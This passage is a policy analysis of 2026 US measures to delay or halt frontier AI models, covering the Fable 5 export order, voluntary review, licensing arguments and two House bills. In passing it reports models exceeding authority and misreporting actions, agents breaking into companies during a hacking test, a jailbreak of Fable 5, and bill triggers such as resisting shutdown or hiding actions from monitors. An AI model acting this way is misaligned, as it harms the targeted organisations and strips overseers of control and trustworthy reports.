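Losing a model they already use can stop customers' work, whereas a delayed launch takes away nothing they already have. The damage grows the longer they have relied on the model, so Fable 5's short time on sale limited the harm in June. A similar order against a model that businesses had used for a year would be much more disruptive.

The best-documented complaint came from Legion LegalTech, whose lawsuit ended before a court examined its claims of harm. Security teams also lost a tool for checking their own code. Chris Wysopal, a co-founder of the security company Veracode, told Roytburg that the usual remedy for a jailbreak is to tell the developer and let it fix the flaw.

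Some costs could continue after a shutdown ends. Greenberg Traurig expects that companies will need controls on indirect use of any future model that officials consider a national security concern.

A review would be harder on smaller developers. Trevor Horwitz of the compliance firm TrustNet told TechTarget that large companies have more resources and more mature security programmes. A start-up with six months of cash left would spend a sixth of it during a thirty-day wait. Few start-ups face this choice yet, because the framework reportedly covers only state-of-the-art models. They could still lose sales if buyers began to treat a federal review as a mark of quality, as some executives TechTarget interviewed thought likely. None of these sources identifies a small developer that has lost money this way.

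### Delays the companies chose

| Delay | Warning before it began | Stated reason | Condition for ending it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 90 minutes by Anthropic's account, hours by the government's | Foreign military intelligence might get the model | None published |
| GPT-5.6 | Talks with officials before the launch | "Mythos-like" capability, according to an unnamed source | None published |
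| Mythos Preview | Anthropic set the timing | Its ability to find and exploit flaws | Safeguards strong enough for public use |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI set the timing | Exceeding its authority and misreporting its actions | Meeting OpenAI's own standard |
| Anthropic's next model | Anthropic set the timing | Protection of the weights, and better alignment with human values | Anthropic's satisfaction with its progress |

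The two kinds of delay differ most in how much warning the company gets. A company that chooses to wait can reassign staff and plan its other launches around the gap. Anthropic used its training delay to set up restricted computing clusters, and it had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, according to Mathur. In June, by contrast, it had an afternoon to decide what to do about Fable 5.

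The conditions for ending a delay were vague in both cases. Officials published no standard for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6. Amodei said Anthropic might extend its training delay if it was "not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". That leaves Anthropic to judge its own work, though the company could at least tell its engineers what remained to be done.

Outsiders can check the government's delays more easily than Anthropic's own, because customers noticed when Fable 5 disappeared and when it returned. Anthropic told investors on 26 October that it would delay training by more than a month. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original November training date or will see training begin. Even this critic believes that Anthropic moved something in its schedule, because false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk.

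According to the same post, Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, so the delays hadn't stopped it from selling new models. Its shares rose on the day Amodei announced the training delay, by about 7% according to Tech Trenches and 8% according to the Financial Times, as cited in HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* (2026). Index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay, but it doesn't suggest that they considered six weeks expensive.

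Competition limits how long a company will wait alone. Zvi concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would let in outside evaluators even if no other company did, but wouldn't slow down more generally unless the whole industry did. A six-week wait is short enough to be consistent with that position. The reluctance follows from the formula for the lead, because a company that waits loses its place only if its rivals don't wait too.

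### The argument about China

Chinese developers don't take part in the American review, so making all American companies wait equally long doesn't protect them from Chinese competition. Risk analysts at RANE say release limits could slow American innovation and help Chinese companies develop and sell rival models. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors tighter Western rules could let companies in less regulated regions move faster.

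Amodei puts the gap between American and Chinese models at six to twelve months. A thirty-day delay would use up 8% to 16% of that. If the waits don't accumulate, the lead would shrink by thirty days once, rather than by another thirty with each new model. But Epoch AI put the lag of open-weight models at about four months, and thirty days is a quarter of that. Waiting could also slow Chinese developers slightly, because they can't train their own models on an American model's answers until they have access to it.

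Some customers are moving to open models. On Vercel, a platform for software developers, these models handled more than half of text traffic in August, up from 13% in April, according to Yeni Şafak. Price seems a likelier cause than the June restrictions, because there was also a lot of price competition between those dates, and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro costs half as much as Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the money spent on the platform.

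Amodei answers the China argument by saying that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back, such as tighter chip controls. He doesn't think this justifies stopping altogether, because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first. He heads a company that competes with Chinese developers, so he would benefit from the chip controls he recommends.

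The other reply is that an unsafe release would do more harm than a late one. The incidents of 2026 support this only indirectly. Google and Meta also disclosed break-ins by their models, and OpenAI was spending over $15 million a month searching for further cases. But a later release date wouldn't have prevented break-ins during testing or training. The feared surge in attacks by people using released models also hadn't arrived by July, according to Michael Daniel, the former White House cyber coordinator.

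The Fable 5 case is more direct evidence, at least of the burden on a developer and its customers. If testers had found Amazon's technique before 9 June, Anthropic could have trained the new classifier before anyone depended on the model. But testers had already spent thousands of hours without finding anything that delayed the launch, so another thirty days might not have been enough to find the technique.

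## Whether voluntary review is a licence, and what a law would need

The US Food and Drug Administration licenses medicines in the ordinary sense of the word. Before selling a new drug, a company must apply to the agency and show that the drug is safe and effective. The agency can refuse, and selling the drug anyway is an offence. A licence in this sense has four parts: a required application, a standard, a power to refuse and a penalty.

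The thirty-day review in the June order has almost none of the features of a licence. No developer has to apply. The NSA's classified threshold determines which models the review covers, but officials have published no standard that a covered model must meet. The order gives nobody the power to refuse a release, and a company that skips the review breaks no law.

The Commerce directive of 12 June gave the government, for two models, some features of a licensing system that the voluntary review lacks. Anthropic needed an export licence before foreigners could use them, the Commerce Department could refuse one, and Howard Lutnick threatened criminal penalties. But the department published no standard for getting the licence. The dispute is therefore mostly about whether companies treat the voluntary review as compulsory because they fear another such order.

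### The case that it is licensing in practice

The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the government's steps together amount to licensing, though none does by itself. By its account, the President now controls what standards new models must meet, who gets them early and when the public gets them, all without authority from Congress. Its main evidence is the order of events. The Commerce Department acted against Anthropic, OpenAI accepted a limited preview two weeks later, and GPT-5.6 reached the public after reports of a "green light". In July, Jeffrey Kessler gave a warning to companies that didn't follow the path in the June order, which is better evidence of pressure than the sequence alone.

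*What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, another think tank, had reached the same conclusion on 26 June, when Fable 5 was offline and the GPT-5.6 preview had just begun. It calls the arrangement a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". Its main complaint is that nobody knew the requirements, and that even the administration did not seem to know what safety measures would make it comfortable with the broad release of a model as capable as Mythos.

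Later events have supported that complaint more than the label. Lutnick withdrew the directive four days after the post appeared, and GPT-5.6 went on general release on 9 July. Conner, who wrote the Center's analysis, still described a "de facto" licensing system in October, but no case like Fable 5 had come to light since August. However, a senior official said in September that the policy was to test "every new frontier model" in the US before Britain, so testing does not seem entirely voluntary.

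The main argument against calling voluntary review a licence is legal. No statute requires a developer to take part, and the June order disclaims any mandatory licence or preclearance. The Semafor column that defended the framework's secrecy suggests another reason. If the review mainly helps the government prepare its defences and its own cyber operations, finishing it doesn't amount to approval. That would explain why the order has no pass mark, but not why officials were trying in June to keep two companies' models away from most users.

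By the four-part test, the United States did not have a licensing system in December 2026. It had an optional review and a power of doubtful legality that officials had used once to stop a release. A developer might reasonably prefer a real licence, because an applicant knows what to file and gets a decision it can challenge in court.

### Favouritism, and the Pentagon's case against Anthropic

Without a published standard, it's hard to tell whether officials treat companies alike. The Center for American Progress imagines officials secretly choosing the Republican National Committee, but not its Democratic counterpart, as a trusted partner before an election. It also imagines them holding back one company's model while letting a rival in which the President's family had invested release its own. The Center offers no evidence that either has happened.

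Anthropic's history with the Pentagon makes these fears harder to dismiss, although that dispute was over a contract rather than a model release. Talks about AI for classified systems broke down in February 2026, and the Defense Department then labelled the company a supply-chain risk. According to the Center, OpenAI signed its own contract for such work a day after the government acted against Anthropic. The California judge ruled the designation unlawful retaliation, but the appeals panel in Washington sided with the Pentagon in the separate case.

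The administration denies any connection. David Sacks said the export-control order had nothing to do with the Pentagon dispute, and Kessler testified that it was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks. Officials also asked OpenAI to hold back a model even though it had a Pentagon contract, which gives the administration's account some support. The Center itself accepts that the action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar.

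Still, OpenAI kept about 20 customers during its preview, while Anthropic lost all of its Fable 5 users. Anthropic's refusal to withdraw the model voluntarily may fully explain the difference, or hostility to the company may have contributed. Outsiders can't tell because officials gave neither company public written reasons.

### Two bills that would let the government stop a model

Two bipartisan bills introduced in the House on 23 July would give the government explicit power to halt a model. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), H.R. 9925, comes from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), H.R. 9917, would let the Homeland Security Secretary, acting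 through the head of CISA, order a slowdown or shutdown.

| | FRONTIER Act, as introduced | AI Kill Switch Act | Commerce directive of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An "imminent catastrophic risk" | A serious incident that has already happened, outside testing | A reported risk that foreign military intelligence would get the models |
| Evidence | A preliminary determination at first, then a written finding with facts and reasons | A determination that the incident occurred, after consulting two other officials | None published |
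| Time limit | 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 days | None stated | None |
| Notice to the developer | Notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent | None required | 90 minutes by Anthropic's account, hours by the government's |
| Court review | Only after a 90-day order, except for constitutional claims | Federal appeals court in Washington, if the company files within 60 days | A customer sued, but no court ruled |
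| Open-weight models | Covered | Covered only if the developer also offers hosted access or something similar | Not at issue |

The FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model might do this by helping someone build a cyberweapon, for example, or by carrying out an attack with no meaningful human oversight. The risk is "imminent" if it is "present or impending". Read literally, this means the risk must exist now, but the catastrophe need not be close.

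Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes the bill's system of outside verifiers, supports the bill but wants the government to be able to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent. Read literally, the bill's wording would already let officials act fairly early. That would ease Fathom's concern, but it would also give more room to an administration that wanted to punish a company.

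The FRONTIER Act would not license models either. Large developers would have to file a disclosure statement and pay a fee before operating a frontier model, but the bill gives officials no stated power to reject a complete filing. The bill would license verifiers, and developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire one. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to report it to the Commerce Secretary. Its work would cover models that only the company's staff use, which the thirty-day review can miss.

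The Secretary could stop a developer from publishing the weights of an open-weight model. The order would also cover modified versions and later models trained largely on the restricted model's answers. But it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly work with them, so a hospital that had already downloaded the weights could keep using them.

The AI Kill Switch Act targets models that escape control. Its triggers include a model that interferes with a shutdown, hides its actions from monitoring or pursues a goal its developer didn't intend. An order could also follow if a model's unintended conduct killed at least 10 people or caused at least $100 million in damage. A criminal's attack on a hospital using a model that followed instructions probably wouldn't trigger the power, however much damage it did.

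The bill also excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", so it may not cover the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's agents were taking a hacking test when they attacked the company. Officials could argue that the exclusion ends when an agent escapes, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. OpenAI could reply that "other structured testing" has no such limit. A law written for escaped models should specify whether the exclusion still applies after an escape.

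The sponsor's copy of the bill has a drafting date of 13 July, at least a week before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. That weakens the concern, raised in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), that the bill is a knee-jerk reaction to the attack. The article also quotes a better objection from Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who fears that a federal standard would become a "false baseline of safety", with companies meeting the minimum instead of competing to exceed it.

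The duty to build an off switch would change little for hosted models. Anthropic took Fable 5 offline within about five hours of receiving Lutnick's letter. According to Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the bill would also require developers to be able to slow or suspend a system. Those options could matter more to a hospital or a power company that depends on a model and can't safely lose it suddenly.

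The two developers most involved want different protections. OpenAI objected in June to making government approval of customers a "long-term default" and asked for a repeatable process. Either bill would at least put the procedure in public law. Anthropic proposed in October that the government should have to ask a court to block a dangerous model. Both bills instead let officials act first and leave the company to challenge them afterwards. Making the government prove its case first would benefit Anthropic, but it would also help with a constitutional problem.

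### The free-speech objection

American courts are deeply suspicious of prior restraint, or stopping publication in advance instead of punishing unlawful speech afterwards. A rule requiring approval before a model's release could look like a prior restraint. That argument is strongest for an open-weight model, because releasing it means publishing a file.

Export law has a close precedent. In 1999 a federal appeals panel in California sided with the mathematician Daniel Bernstein, who wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program without an export licence. The panel treated the code as speech and the licensing rules as a prior restraint. The court then withdrew the decision so that more judges could rehear the case, and the government loosened its rules before they decided it. The decision therefore doesn't bind later courts, but a company challenging a licence for AI weights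 would certainly cite it.

Approval before release could also affect what a model says about politics. The Center for American Progress points out that the administration has already issued an order against "woke AI", and fears that officials could secretly demand changes to a model's answers before allowing its release. A company would have a strong reason to agree if its model was finished and a rival was close behind.

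The usual reply is that the government may regulate what software does even if the code also expresses ideas. A federal appeals court in New York accepted this argument in 2001, when it upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs. A model that can break into a company's network is at least as much a tool as that program was. But the argument covers only the dangerous function, so an order that blocked only help with hacking would be easier to defend than a complete shutdown. When Fable 5 went offline, people also lost a model they used to write essays and draft contracts.

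In *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about film censorship, the Supreme Court allowed a state to require approval before a screening only with strict procedural safeguards. The censor had to approve the film quickly or go to court, a judge had to decide promptly, and the censor had to prove that the film was unlawful. Courts have not settled whether these rules apply to AI models. If they do, the FRONTIER Act would be vulnerable, because an order could last 45 days before a court could hear an ordinary challenge, and the company would then have to sue. Anthropic's proposal fits the 1965 rules much better.

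### Fable 5 under the FRONTIER Act

If the FRONTIER Act had been law on 12 June, Lutnick could have begun by issuing a provisional order against Fable 5, based only on a preliminary determination of imminent catastrophic risk. He would have had to either give Anthropic notice and a chance to fix the problem or explain in writing why there was no time. The bill sets no minimum period, so the government could have argued that 90 minutes was enough.

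The order would have been more useful to Anthropic than the letter it received. Lutnick would have had to describe the danger, state what would end the restriction, and explain any possible repair. He could also have limited the order to particular uses or safeguards, for example by telling Anthropic to block the technique Amazon had found and leaving the rest of Fable 5 running. He wouldn't have needed to define the restriction by nationality, the condition that made a partial shutdown impractical in June.

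The bill might not have brought the model back much sooner. Anthropic could have requested a hearing on the first day, but Lutnick would have had until 12 July to decide, and the actual restrictions ended on 30 June. He would have had to answer a separate request to withdraw the order within 14 days, by 26 June. If he had denied every request, the provisional order would have expired by 27 July unless he replaced it with a final one.

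A final order would have needed a written finding, and Amazon's discovery alone would have been weak evidence for one, because several vulnerabilities and one working exploit fall far short of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Anthropic's argument that other models could do the same might have helped less than the company hoped. The bill excludes risk from information that people can already get elsewhere, but it doesn't count other AI models as sources of that information. Anthropic could have relied on the fact that the flaws were already publicly known, but probably not on GPT-5.5's ability to find them too.

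The customers would have been worse off in one respect, their access to the courts. Legion LegalTech sued on 23 June, when a provisional order would still have been in force, and the bill lets courts hear only constitutional claims at that stage. If Lutnick had then withdrawn the order without issuing a final one, no court could have considered Legion's other arguments. He would have had to publish his reasons for withdrawing the order, with any redactions explained, but not the provisional order itself. Congress would have been better off, because its committees would have received the order and its preliminary basis by 15 June, three days before four House members wrote to Lutnick about the legal basis for his letter.

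Lutnick might also have avoided the bill's procedure. The bill makes emergency orders the only way for anyone in the government, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, and developers could sue if officials used any other method. But the reported concern in June was that foreign military intelligence might get the models. Lutnick could have called this an ordinary export-control matter and sent the same letter. To prevent that, the bill would have to cover any restriction based on what a model can do, whatever reason officials gave. It should also let a judge review a provisional order within days.

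The AI Kill Switch Act would not have helped the government with Fable 5. The model did what Amazon's researchers asked, so there was no escape or unintended conduct to trigger an order.

### Congress after the November elections

Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. The result improves the prospects for AI legislation, but President Trump can still veto it. If every member voted, an override would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans to join all the Democrats. A veto is a real possibility because Trump has praised the companies' "self-policing" and the FRONTIER Act would restrict his powers as well as theirs.

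The partnership behind the bill has also weakened. In September, Obernolte hoped for a November hearing and thought a combined AI package could be ready for a floor vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). On 19 November, Trahan instead released an outline of a rewrite. The original bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting, while the rewrite would let stricter state laws stand (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*).

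According to Lau and colleagues, Politico reported that the new version would also expand incident reporting and require audits when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was prepared to go ahead without him. She had not released the full text by the end of November. Neither account mentions any change to the emergency orders.

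If the two bills don't pass before this Congress ends in early January, they will lapse and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The AI Kill Switch Act has the support of Nathaniel Moran, a Republican who co-chairs a new House caucus on AI safety with two Democrats. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has also called for the government to have the power to halt the deployment of models that pose catastrophic risks.

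The new majority won't need the President's signature to investigate. The Center for American Progress wants hearings on the Fable 5 order and the GPT-5.6 preview. Committees could also subpoena the framework, though the administration might resist. Some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a special House panel on AI because they want to keep the subject for themselves.
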